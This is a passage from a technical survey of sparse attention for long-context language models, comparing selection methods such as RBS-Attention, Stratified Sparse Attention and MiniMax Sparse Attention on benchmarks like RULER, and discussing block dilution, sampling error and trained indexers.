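These tolerances may be lower in everyday use. Every test prompt stated the question both before and after the text, so the model processed the text with the question already in context. The researchers also matched the number of probe queries to the length of the questions, using 512 for the two tasks with several questions and 256 for the others. MInference's standard 64 would have covered only part of the question and instructions.

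### What longer texts allow

Nawrot and colleagues found that, at a given sparsity, performance fell less on longer texts. They measured the fall as relative error, the share of the full-attention score that a sparse method loses. For example, a fall from 50 to 40 is a relative error of 0.2. The next table shows their results, averaged over all tasks and methods, and the token counts they imply.

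| Text length | Error at a 1/20 budget | Budget for an error of 0.2 | The same in tokens | Error with 1,638 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.33 | 1/10 | 1,638 | 0.20 |
| 32,768 | 0.26 | 1/15 | 2,185 | 0.26 |
| 65,536 | 0.20 | 1/20 | 3,277 | Above 0.20 |

To keep the error at 0.2, the number of tokens the model attends to has to double when the text becomes four times as long, so it grows with the square root of the length. A fixed budget of 1,638 tokens is too small for a text of 32,768 tokens, and at 65,536 it covers 1/40 of the text, a smaller fraction than any in the study. If the square-root trend continued, a text of about 1 million tokens would need a budget of 13,000, or 1/80 of the text, but that is a long way to extrapolate from three lengths.

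Losing a fifth of the score is also a large loss. Under a stricter error limit of 0.1, the models needed about 1/5 of the text at both 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, and only slightly less at 65,536. The number of tokens they need therefore grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

Nawrot and colleagues suggest that new information becomes rarer as a text goes on. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that some of the tokens a method keeps are fixed in number. Their version of SnapKV always keeps the first 4 tokens and the latest 128. With a budget of 1/20 of the tokens, these take up 16% of the budget at 16,384 tokens but only 4% at 65,536.

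In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) found that models tolerated about the same sparsity at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens on LOFT, a benchmark of retrieval and question answering. That study picked the highest-scoring tokens exactly, while *The Sparse Frontier* used approximate methods. The greater tolerance for sparsity in longer texts reported in *The Sparse Frontier* may therefore partly reflect how its methods select tokens.

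### A larger sparse model or a smaller full one

Sparse attention can be worthwhile even when it lowers a model's score, if the alternative is a smaller model. By the counting rules from the first section, Qwen2.5-7B with full attention needs about 5.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations to process 128,000 tokens, and the 14-billion-parameter version needs 11.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>. If the larger model skips 90% of the comparisons, its total falls to 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, plus the operations used for selection, so it needs less computation than the smaller model.

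Nawrot and colleagues made such comparisons across all model sizes, counting arithmetic for prefill and bytes read for decoding. With Qwen2.5 at 128,000 tokens, the settings that scored best for a given amount of arithmetic or bytes read were all highly sparse. For prefill, these settings skipped 80% to 93% of the comparisons between tokens, while skipping 95% was too much. For decoding, even 95% sparsity was better than switching to a smaller model. Gemma 3 showed the same advantage in decoding but not in prefill, where its window layers already avoid most of the attention computation.

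Their formula for prefill counts the whole attention matrix, including the half that the causal mask removes, so it overstates attention's share of the work. The example above leaves that half out, and the larger sparse model still needs less compute. In decoding, the saving depends on how many requests share the model's weights. At 128,000 tokens, the cache makes up 35% of the bytes read for a single request, but nearly all of them for a batch of 64.

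A larger sparse model can have this advantage and still fail one task completely, because the scores are averages over nine tasks. Suppose a small model with full attention scores 60 on every task, while a larger sparse model scores 70 on eight tasks and 10 on the ninth. The larger model wins with an average of 63.3, but someone who needs the ninth task would be much better off with the small model.

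RULER averages can also hide large losses on single tasks. With 13 tasks, a fall from 100 to 0 on one of them lowers the average by only 7.7 points. In *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), MInference averaged 83.6 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 89.7 for full attention. Its single-needle score was only about one point lower than full attention's, but its multi-key score was 70.7, compared with 99.7. HySparse, a trained sparse design, averaged 90.6 on 11 RULER tasks at 16,000 tokens, compared with 93.6 for full attention. On the common-words task, it scored 40.2, compared with 74.5. That loss lowers the 11-task average by 3.1 points, enough to account for the whole difference.

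Fewer operations don't always save time, but a timed comparison from November 2026 supports the equal-compute result. In *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026) group tokens with similar keys into blocks of about 2,048, wherever the tokens occur in the text. Each query attends to the blocks that match it best, up to about 1/16 of the text. They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, in which only a quarter of the layers use full attention. The RULER column averages five tasks.

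| Model | Prefill, 1 million tokens | RULER, 512K | RULER, 1 million | MRCR, 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, full attention | 144 s | 82.8 | 63.2 | 0.412 |
| 4B, sparse | 49 s | 81.8 | 55.2 | 0.399 |
| 2B, full attention | 56 s | 66.5 | 48.9 | 0.198 |

The sparse 4B model was faster than the 2B model and did better on every test. It still scored 8 points lower on RULER at 1 million tokens than it did with full attention, mainly because of losses on multi-key retrieval. Kobayashi and colleagues chose five harder RULER tasks because most of the others are too easy to show differences between the methods. The 4B model's average over all 13 tasks stays close to its average with full attention.

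### Reasoning and agents

*The Sparse Frontier* leaves out methods that train a model with sparse attention. It also leaves out reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so errors can build up. In *Lil*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five sparse decoding methods on mathematics problems and found that answers became up to 90% longer. At that length, each step has to be 1.9 times as fast for the whole answer to take the same time. The extra text was largely repetition, which the researchers measured by how well the text compressed.

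Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, set Quest's budget to roughly 10% of the usual answer length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 67.0%, and its answers grew from 5,413 to 13,274 tokens on average. By their estimate, it read 18% more of the cache in total than with full attention. They also timed the model on the 87 problems with the longest solutions:

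| Attention | Budget in tokens | Correct | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 75.9% | 45.9 min |
| Quest | 448 | 9.2% | 61.9 min |
| Quest | 1,024 | 64.4% | 45.1 min |
| Quest | 2,048 | 72.4% | 39.0 min |
| Quest | 4,096 | 72.4% | 40.5 min |

The smallest attention budget was the slowest. A larger one cut the running time by about 15%, far less than expected from the reduction in attention alone.

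Sparse attention does much less harm at some steps than at others. When Guan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B use sparse attention only at the 15% of steps where it was most uncertain about the next token, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7%. When they used it at the same number of randomly chosen steps, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. Most of the damage came from keys and values that the model had earlier computed with sparse attention. When they recomputed these with full attention at uncertain steps, sparse attention with a budget of 2,048 tokens matched full attention's accuracy on the 87 problems and took 24% less time.

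Joshi and colleagues report much higher tolerance for skipped attention. Qwen3.5-27B attended to only 2% of the earlier tokens while decoding, yet it scored within about 2 points of full attention on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with only slightly longer answers. They also tested it as an agent fixing real software bugs. On the 58 tasks where all runs finished properly, it solved 45 with full attention and 44 with the 2% budget. On 70 tasks, including those where runs used up their allowed steps, it solved 50 and 47. Such small differences could be due to chance. Many other runs are missing from the comparison, often because the server crashed or stalled while running the sparse attention software.

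Model size could explain part of the contrast with Quest's results, since Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on hard RULER tasks at the same 2% budget. The selection method also differed, because Joshi and colleagues computed every token's score and kept the highest-scoring tokens. This shows how few tokens the model needs but saves little work. With the positions already known, their GPU program ran attention up to 10.5 times as fast as full attention at this budget. When they added a simple selector to find the positions, the speedup fell to 2.5 times, and they did not measure the model's accuracy with that selector.

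## Why does input-dependent selection still miss tokens it needs?

A selector can miss important tokens because it scores them in blocks that are too large, because its approximate score ranks them incorrectly, or because the budget is too small for a head that spreads its attention weight over many tokens.

### One matching key in a large block

Many selectors score a block by the average of its keys. Suppose one key in a block of 64 has a score of 12 with the query and the other 63 have scores of 0, so the average is about 0.19. A second block in which every key has a score of 0.5 ranks higher, even though the exponentials that determine the attention weights add up to about 162,800 in the first block and only 106 in the second. A selector that picks the second block over the first loses about 1,500 times as much attention weight as it gains.

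Song, Wei and Peng (2026) call this mean dilution in *RBS-Attention*. They measured each block's radius, the distance from its average key to the key farthest from it. The larger a block's radius, the more its average key understated its rank. The 20% of blocks with the largest radii included 39.5% of the blocks in the top 5% by attention weight, about twice the share expected by chance.

The radius limits how far any single key can exceed the average. With $c$ the average key and $r$ the radius,

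$$\max_k\, q\cdot k\;\le\; q\cdot c+\|q\|\,r .$$

In the example, suppose the query has length 4, the matching key has length 3 and points the same way, and the other 63 keys are zero. The radius is about 2.95, and the limit is 0.19 + 4 × 2.95, or 12, which is exactly the best score in the block. But if the nonzero key were at right angles to the query, and so scored zero, the limit would still be 11.8. A selector that ranked blocks by this limit alone would use part of its budget on such blocks. Quest's bound has the same problem.

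RBS-Attention, a prefill method that needs no training, therefore uses two tests. The first scores each block by its average key $c$. The second adds a fraction $\beta$ of the radius term, which gives $q\cdot c+\beta\,\|q\|\,r$. The fraction is 0 for blocks whose radius $r$ is below the head's median and rises to 1 at the 90th percentile. Each test exponentiates the scores and keeps the blocks that reach about a fifth of the highest one. The model attends to every block that passes either test, along with the first and most recent blocks.

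The next table shows RULER scores for Qwen3-32B. The number in brackets is the estimated share of block pairs that each method kept. FlashPrefill is a similar method that scores blocks using only averages. The last column shows the average score across six context lengths.

| Method | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 93.3 | 89.7 | 80.7 | 89.52 |
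| RBS-Attention | 91.1 (73%) | 89.5 (18%) | 80.6 (6%) | 88.65 (31%) |
| MInference | 92.6 (100%) | 87.6 (87%) | 81.0 (48%) | 88.63 (84%) |
| FlashPrefill | 91.0 (81%) | 81.5 (27%) | 68.1 (10%) | 83.40 (39%) |

On InfiniteBench's key-value task, full attention retrieved 24.4% of the values, RBS-Attention 20.4% and FlashPrefill 14.8%. The second test seems to recover only part of what averaging loses.

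Other results from Song and colleagues leave some doubt about how much the radius contributes. On 130 RULER examples, with every selector keeping about 5.3% of the block pairs, RBS-Attention scored 76.7 and averages alone scored 73.6, a difference that could be due to chance. With blocks of 64 or 256 tokens instead of 128, RBS-Attention did worse than averages alone. A supplementary test of the same thresholds on Qwen3-32B at 128,000 tokens gave a score of 63.9, far below the 80.6 from the other evaluation, although Song and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

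Smaller blocks dilute a matching key less, but they require storing and scoring more summaries. In *AB-Sparse*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads differ greatly in how small their blocks need to be. They let each head in two models attend to 4,096 of 32,000 tokens and compared blocks of 16, 32 and 64 tokens. Some heads had almost the same recall at every size, but with 32-token blocks others fell to less than a tenth of their best recall.

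AB-Sparse therefore sets the block size separately for each head, choosing the largest size that keeps recall on 50 Wikipedia texts close to the level with 16-token blocks. Every head still attends to the same number of tokens. Average recall was 89.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 77.8% on Qwen3-8B when every head used 32-token blocks. It was 98% on both models when each head had its own block size, even though the average block was larger. The 98% appears to be relative to the recall with 16-token blocks. To save memory, AB-Sparse stores its block summaries at 4 bits per number.

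When Liu and colleagues added this to Quest with a budget of 4%, average RULER scores rose by 2.2 to 5.4 points on three models. These gains closed between a quarter and two thirds of the gap to full attention, so block size explains only part of the loss.

Coarse blocks also waste budget on unimportant tokens, as RRAttention's did. In *DisSparse*, Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that, in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on one text, selecting whole blocks took about twice as many tokens as selecting single tokens to cover 95% of the attention weight. They rearrange the cache after prefill so that tokens that received much attention share blocks, which reduced the number of selected blocks by up to 14%.

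### A cheap score that ranks tokens wrongly

Even with small blocks, a score that takes little compute is only an estimate, and its errors cause more misses when there are many similar candidates. Suppose the right block has a true score of 8, all the others have 5, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the selector keeps the ten blocks with the highest estimates, it misses the right one about 5% of the time when there are 100 others, and about a quarter of the time when there are 1,000.

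*SparDA* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often selection misses the needle in RULER texts of 64,000 tokens, using MiniCPM4.1-8B, a model trained with sparse attention. The model attends to 96 blocks of 64 tokens at each decoding step. These always include the first block and the 32 most recent, so the selector picks the other 63 from the roughly 990 remaining blocks.

The comparison covers three ways to pick those blocks. The model's own selector compares the query with averages of 32 neighbouring keys. SparDA uses a small trained component that predicts in one layer which blocks the next layer will need, so the system can fetch them early. The third method, a near-exact reference, averages only two keys at a time and is too slow for normal use. Needle recall is the share of answer-containing blocks that a method selects.

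| RULER task | Score, full attention | Score, own selector | Score, SparDA | Needle recall, near-exact | Needle recall, own selector | Needle recall, SparDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle (easiest) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Multi-key 1 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Multi-key 2 | 100 | 85 | 85 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Multi-key 3 | 100 | 75 | 65 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
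| Variable tracing | 52 | 69 | 66 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Common words | 41 | 11 | 11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Frequent words | 92 | 93 | 93 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Each task had only 20 examples, so the 10-point difference between the two selectors on multi-key 3 comes from two answers. Needle recall fell by much more than that between the first and the later multi-key tasks, and it fell with all three selections. Since the near-exact reference missed the needle nearly as often as the others, poor ranking can't be the main reason for the drop.

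A likely explanation is that only a few heads attend to the needle. Many heads may attend to a strange sentence in ordinary text, but when the needle is one of hundreds with the same form, only the retrieval heads that match its key attend to it. If needle recall counts all heads, it can be low even when the retrieval heads have selected the right block. This would also explain how the model could answer 85% of the multi-key 2 questions using its own selector, with a needle recall of 0.26.

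Needle recall also doesn't reliably predict accuracy for other reasons. On the variable-tracing task, SparDA kept more of the relevant blocks than the model's own selector but scored lower. On the frequent-words task, the model needs only a small part of the list to answer, so the score stayed above 90 even with very low recall. The measurements also cover only decoding, so they exclude any damage from sparse attention during prefill.

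Selecting the same number of tokens by exact and by approximate scores gives a clearer estimate of how much poor ranking lowers accuracy. In *Stratified Sparse Attention*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested sparse attention on six of the harder RULER tasks at 128,000 tokens, with each query attending to 2% of the text. Their approximate scores came from PQCache, which compresses each key to a 16-byte code. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.3 with full attention, 56.1 with the tokens that had the highest exact scores, and 39.7 with those that had the highest approximate scores. Poor ranking therefore accounts for about half of the drop from full attention on Llama-3.1-8B, and about 70% on Ministral-3-8B.

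One remedy is to train the approximate selection score on better targets. When Fu and colleagues trained SparDA's predictor to match the near-exact reference instead of averages of 32 keys, its RULER score on MiniCPM4.1-8B rose from 75.7 to 78.7. The next section covers models that learn their selector during training.

### Weight spread over many tokens

The other half of Llama-3.1-8B's loss remained even with exact scores, so the model was keeping too few tokens. Suppose two heads each attend to 10,000 tokens and may keep 100. In the first head, the 100 highest-scoring tokens hold 95% of the weight. The second head gives every token the same weight. Top-k selection, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, works for the first head but discards 99% of the second head's weight.

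FlexPrefill and XAttention use a coverage target, also known as top-p. With a target of 90% of the attention weight, the first head would need fewer than 100 tokens and the second would need 9,000. *QASparse* (2026) reports that even within a head, neighbouring queries can need very different numbers of tokens to reach the same target.

Top-p is harder to run than top-k because it has to estimate each token's weight as well as rank the tokens. Twilight, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe it, first picks a generous fixed number of pages, then removes the lowest-weighted tokens until just enough remain to reach the target. It estimates the weights from a 4-bit copy of the cache. In their measurements, choosing tokens took between 40% and 76% of a layer's time, and the share was largest for long texts and many simultaneous requests.

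DisSparse speeds this up by sorting block scores into a histogram, so that it can find the cutoff in one pass instead of searching repeatedly, and by choosing the next layer's blocks while the current layer is still running. Its selection was 1.17 to 1.80 times as fast as Twilight's. *Double-P* (2026) saves work by applying the coverage target twice, first to choose clusters of tokens and then to decide which of those clusters need exact attention. It estimates attention for the rest, much as RetroInfer does.

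Top-p selection can reach its coverage target without keeping the token the model needs, since an attention sink alone can supply most of the required attention weight. When a head spreads its weight evenly, top-p has to keep so many tokens that it loses most of the computational savings.

### Sampling the remainder

Sampling takes a different approach to spread-out weight. A method picks some tokens at random and gives each one extra weight to stand in for those it skipped, as a pollster does with a sample of voters. Let $w_i=e^{s_i}$ be the exponential of token $i$'s score and $v_i$ its value. Full attention divides $\sum_i w_i v_i$ by $\sum_i w_i$. If the method picks token $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $Z_i$ is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

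$$\hat o=\frac{\sum_i (Z_i/\pi_i)\,w_i v_i}{\sum_i (Z_i/\pi_i)\,w_i}.$$

The average of $Z_i$ over many draws is $\pi_i$, so the average of $Z_i/\pi_i$ is 1. The numerator and denominator therefore equal their exact values on average. The fraction can still be biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

The four-token example from the first section shows both effects. Its exponentials were 2.72, 20.09, 1.00 and 7.39, its values were 4, 10, 8 and 2, and its exact output was 7.52. Suppose the method always keeps token 2, picks one of the other three with equal chance, and triples the weight of the one it picks:

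| Token picked | Top | Bottom | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 233.5 | 28.2 | 8.27 |
| 3 | 224.9 | 23.1 | 9.74 |
| 4 | 245.2 | 42.3 | 5.80 |
| Average | 234.5 | 31.2 | 7.94 |

The averages of the top and bottom match the exact totals of 234.51 and 31.19, but the average output is slightly too high. Individual draws are off by much more.

This variation is a serious problem for retrieving a needle. If a method has a 2% chance of picking each token, it misses the needle 98% of the time and counts it 50 times when it does pick it. The standard deviation of the needle's estimated contribution is $\sqrt{0.98/0.02}$, or 7, times its true contribution. For 1,000 tokens with equal weights and values, the errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of their total is only 22% of the total. Sampling can therefore estimate a broad average well but can't reliably find one particular token.

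MagicPIG relies on sampling alone. Its hash function tends to give matching queries and keys the same code, so it picks high-scoring tokens more often, and it then corrects the weights. vAttention always keeps the highest-scoring tokens and samples the rest with equal probability. On the hard RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.9 with full attention. Using a fiftieth of the text, it scored 69.0 with PQCache's top-k, 64.4 with vAttention and 16.3 with MagicPIG. MagicPIG's low score fits the variance argument, although a competing team ran the test.

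Stratified Sparse Attention lets the cheap scores guide the sampling as well. It works in four steps:

1. It turns the cheap scores into estimated weights $q_i$ that sum to 1.
2. For a budget of $k$ tokens, it finds the number $\lambda$ for which $\sum_i\min(1,\lambda q_i)=k$. Every token with $\lambda q_i\ge 1$ is kept.
3. It spends the rest of the budget on random draws from the remaining tokens, with chances proportional to $q_i$.
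4. It computes exact scores for the selected tokens and divides the exponential of each sampled token by that token's probability of being picked.

In the four-token example with a budget of two and accurate estimates, this method again keeps token 2, but now picks token 1, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. The denominator is then exact on every draw. The corresponding outputs are 7.86, 9.29 and 7.15, which are closer together than before, and their weighted average is 7.52.

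Joshi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the share of attention left to sampling and with the approximate score's worst underestimate among the remaining tokens, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Sampling therefore still depends on a good ranking, because a needle whose score is far too low will almost never be drawn.

The next table shows their results on the hard RULER tasks at 128,000 tokens, with a budget of one fiftieth. The last three columns use the same scores, which take little compute.

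| Model | Full attention | Top-k, exact scores | Top-k | vAttention | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 81.5 | 71.9 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

On Ministral-3-8B, the score rose from 63.8 with the best earlier practical method to 69.3, or 85% of the full-attention score. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached only 67% of the full-attention score. On Qwen3.5-9B, there was almost no lost score to recover.

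The averages also hide opposite effects on different retrieval tasks. On Ministral-3-8B, switching from top-k to Stratified Sparse Attention raised the multi-key 3 score from 32 to 71 but lowered the multi-key 2 score from 63 to 50. Full attention scored 90 on multi-key 3 and 100 on multi-key 2. Each draw from the remainder leaves room for one fewer high-scoring token, which could explain the lower multi-key 2 score.

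The gains were larger on long answers. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems with the same budget, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.3 with full attention, 59.8 with Stratified Sparse Attention, 48.3 with exact top-k and 36.7 with approximate top-k. Stratified Sparse Attention's guided sampling did better than even exact top-k, which suggests that the tokens outside the top 2% have an important combined effect even when each matters little.

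The method saves time only on very long texts. For a single request on an H200 GPU, its attention was slower than full attention at 128,000 tokens, the length in the table above, but 1.79 times as fast at 1 million tokens. With 16 requests at 1 million tokens, it was 2.96 times as fast.

### Is spread-out attention a real barrier?

Several months before *Stratified Sparse Attention*, an overlapping group of researchers argued in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that spread-out attention does not make full attention necessary. With exact top-k at a 2% budget, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost over a third of its score on hard RULER tasks. vAttention at the same budget brought it close to full attention, along with every other Qwen2.5 and Ministral model in that test. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from always taking the top tokens, not from sparsity itself.

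The later results support only part of this. Sampling recovers some of what top-k loses, but vAttention with PQCache's scores got 78.7 on Ministral-3-8B at 32,000 tokens, well below full attention's 89.3. The earlier paper mostly used exact scores, so the quality of the approximate scores probably explains much of the difference. Spread-out attention seems to be an obstacle for top-k that sampling can reduce if the selector is good enough.

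*Inference Time Context Sparsity* also argues mathematically that even full attention can't pass on every detail of its weights. A head turns the weights of $N$ tokens into an output of $d$ numbers, typically 128, so when $N$ is larger than $d+1$, different sets of weights can produce the same output.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with 128 entries is also a weighted average of at most 129 of those vectors. If an attention head's value vectors have 128 entries, some set of 129 tokens with suitable weights could therefore reproduce its output, however evenly the head spreads its attention. But the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find those tokens, and they may not be the ones with the highest scores. A head that averages over a whole list may not need to preserve each weight, but it needs the right average, and dropping tokens can change that average.

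### What theory says about cheaper attention

Josh Alman and Zhao Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), asked whether any algorithm could compute attention much faster than by comparing all pairs. They consider $n$ queries and $n$ keys whose dimension grows in proportion to $\log n$, and they require a very small error in every output, at most 1 divided by a power of $n$. The answer depends on the largest number $B$ that the queries, keys and values may contain:

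- If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention in time nearly proportional to $n$.
- If $B$ reaches a sufficiently large multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, no algorithm can do it in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false.

That hypothesis is, roughly, that no method can solve hard enough logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables much faster than trying every combination. Most researchers in the field consider it plausible, but nobody has proved it.

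Scores in this setting can be as large as $B^2$, so at the threshold they reach about $\log n$. That is roughly the score one token needs to outweigh $n$ others, like the 11.7 in the key-value example from the third section. Below the threshold, attention is smooth enough for a short polynomial to approximate the exponentials, so the algorithm doesn't have to handle each pair separately. Above it, attention can be sharp enough to pick out the best match for every query. Key-value retrieval needs this kind of sharp attention, but finding all those matches is a search problem that takes close to $n^2$ time under the same hypothesis.

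If the hypothesis holds, the result rules out a selector that closely matches full attention on every input while its total computation grows much more slowly than the square of the length. It still allows large practical savings. A method that skips 98% of the comparisons does $n^2/50$ of them, which is still quadratic. The work done by RBS-Attention's selector also grows quadratically, since it compares every query with one average for each block of 128 keys. The lower bound concerns the worst possible inputs, and the keys of a trained model may have structure that makes searching easier. The bound also assumes a much smaller error than a model may need to answer correctly. It applies to all the queries of a prompt together, whereas a single decoding step takes only linear time even with full attention.

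## Does training a model with sparse attention solve the problem?

Most of the methods so far are applied to models already trained with full attention. That training didn't reward keys that a selector could find with little compute. Training with sparse attention could help because the model can adapt its queries and keys to the selection, and the selector can learn which tokens matter instead of following a hand-written rule. The theoretical limit on fast attention doesn't rule this out, since training may steer a model away from the worst cases.

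Selection is hard to train because it is a yes-or-no decision. Training adjusts each number in the direction that improves the predictions. But a slight change in a block's score usually leaves the same blocks selected, so the predictions stay the same and training has no signal for whether to raise or lower the score.

### From NSA to DeepSeek Sparse Attention

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes two designs from early 2025 that train the model with sparse attention from the start and rely on next-token prediction alone to improve the selection. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) combines attention over compressed summaries of all blocks, over the full tokens of a few selected blocks, and over a sliding window. The summaries also determine which blocks the model selects, and training can improve them because they contribute to the output. Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA)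 uses very large blocks and scores each by its average key, so it has the dilution problem that coarse blocks cause in untrained selectors.

DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, scores single tokens and trains the scores directly. Its selector, the lightning indexer, is a small extra attention computation with its own queries and keys. Zhang, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, give its score for token $i$ and the query at position $t$ as

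$$s_t(i)=\sum_{h=1}^{H_I} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,h}\cdot k^I_i\right).$$

Each of the $H_I$ indexing heads computes the dot product of its own query and the token's indexing key, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The token's score is the sum of these results, weighted by $w_{t,h}$, which depends on the query. If two heads have weights of 0.5 and 2, and their dot products are 3 and −4, the token scores 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. The main attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, whatever the length of the text.

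DeepSeek started from a model with full attention. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to reproduce the attention weights of the main heads. It then trained the whole model on roughly 940 billion tokens, with each query attending only to its 2,048 selected tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss compared with the original full-attention model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of attention on two smaller models, using ten tasks that cover question answering, classification and summaries, but not key-value retrieval. On Qwen3-4B, it averaged 45.11, compared with 45.19 for full attention. On Hunyuan-7B, it averaged 41.93, compared with 41.96. The largest loss on Qwen3-4B was from 25.4 to 22.7 on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts.

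DeepSeek Sparse Attention has since spread to other developers. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use it too.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention, step by step

After rejecting window hybrids for M2, MiniMax developed MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) and used it in its M3 model. The experimental version has 109 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 64 query heads in four groups of 16, and each group shares one set of keys and values. For every query, MSA does the following:

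1. **Index scores.** Each group has one extra index query, and each token has one index key that all four groups share. The score of a token is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their dimension.
2. **Block scores.** The text is split into blocks of 128 tokens. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it.
3. **Selection.** Each group keeps 16 blocks, or at most 2,048 tokens. One of them is always the block that contains the query. The groups choose separately, so one can look for a name while another looks for a date.
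4. **Attention.** The 16 heads of the group run ordinary softmax attention over the selected tokens.

Taking the maximum avoids the dilution that comes from averaging. In the earlier example of a block with one matching key, the average score is 0.19, while the maximum is 12. But the indexer then has to score every token.

Large blocks seem to do less damage when the selector still examines every token in them, which may be why block size mattered little in MiniMax's tests. With the number of selected tokens held constant, models using blocks of 32, 64 and 128 tokens scored 66.1, 65.3 and 64.6 on RULER with 32,000-token inputs. With 8,000-token inputs, the largest blocks did best.

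### How the indexer learns

MSA trains its indexer to imitate the main attention. For each query and group, the target $P$ is the average of the attention weights of the group's 16 heads. The indexer's own distribution $P^{\text{idx}}$ comes from applying softmax to its token scores. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero only when they are equal:

$$D=\sum_j P_j\,\ln\frac{P_j}{P^{\text{idx}}_j}.$$

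If the main attention gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the indexer gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6, or about 0.08. Training then raises the index score of the token with the larger weight. Averaging across heads can also preserve the signal from a single retrieval head. If one of 16 heads puts all its weight on the right pair and the others put none there, the target for that pair is still 1/16, which is 128 times the weight that each of 2,048 tokens would get from an even spread.

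For the first 40 billion tokens, the main attention stays full and the indexer learns from all tokens. After that, the loss covers only the tokens in the selected blocks. A block that the indexer wrongly leaves out appears in neither distribution, so the loss doesn't directly reflect the mistake. This follows from the formula, but Lai and colleagues don't measure how often it happens.

The MSA paper reports several versions that failed or worked less well in tests on a model with 10 billion parameters. When the loss that trains the indexer to copy the model's attention could also change the rest of the model, scores on short texts gradually fell, and giving that loss more weight sometimes made training diverge. The paper attributes this to training having simplified the model's attention to make it easier for the indexer to copy. MSA therefore lets the loss change only the indexer.

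Dropping the imitation loss and training the indexer through its contribution to next-token prediction preserved the model's abilities on short texts, but the model did badly at long-context retrieval. So few tokens depend on distant text that next-token prediction gives an indexer little to learn from. With the imitation loss alone, retrieval improved but performance on short texts fell. The initial period of full attention largely solved the short-text problem, so the final design needs only the imitation loss.

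The trained indexer also learned, without being forced, to select the first block of the text, which serves as an attention sink. Adding a learned sink term to the softmax brought no consistent benefit.

### The comparison with full attention

MiniMax trained three versions of the 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used MSA almost from the start, and the third switched from full attention to MSA after 2.6 trillion tokens. On RULER at 32,000 tokens, the full-attention model scored 75.0, the model trained with MSA almost from the start scored 77.5, and the one that switched scored 75.7. At 8,000 tokens, they scored 79.8, 84.2 and 77.2, respectively.

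The model trained with MSA from the start did best at both lengths, as one would expect if it had learned keys that are easier to find. But it also scored 68.4 on a test of understanding web pages from images, compared with 55.6 for full attention. It's hard to see how skipping tokens could cause such a gain, so some of the differences may be variation between training runs.

For longer texts, Lai and colleagues trained the converted model on another 140 billion tokens and tested it at 128,000, where 2,048 tokens are 1.6% of the text:

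| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | MSA, converted |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, overall | 72.00 | 72.12 |
| RULER, multi-key, multi-query and multi-value retrieval | 96.63 | 98.87 |
| RULER, variable tracing | 97.80 | 96.80 |
| RULER, common and frequent words | 46.35 | 45.00 |
| RULER, question answering | 47.80 | 46.80 |
| HELMET, overall | 46.53 | 45.93 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 70.40 | 72.80 |
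| HELMET, re-ranking and retrieved passages | 34.60 | 32.50 |

These results are very good for such a small budget. M2's window hybrids were also conversions, but they lost far more on retrieval and word extraction at the same length. The largest loss here is 2.1 points, on the HELMET tasks where the wrong passages resemble the right one.

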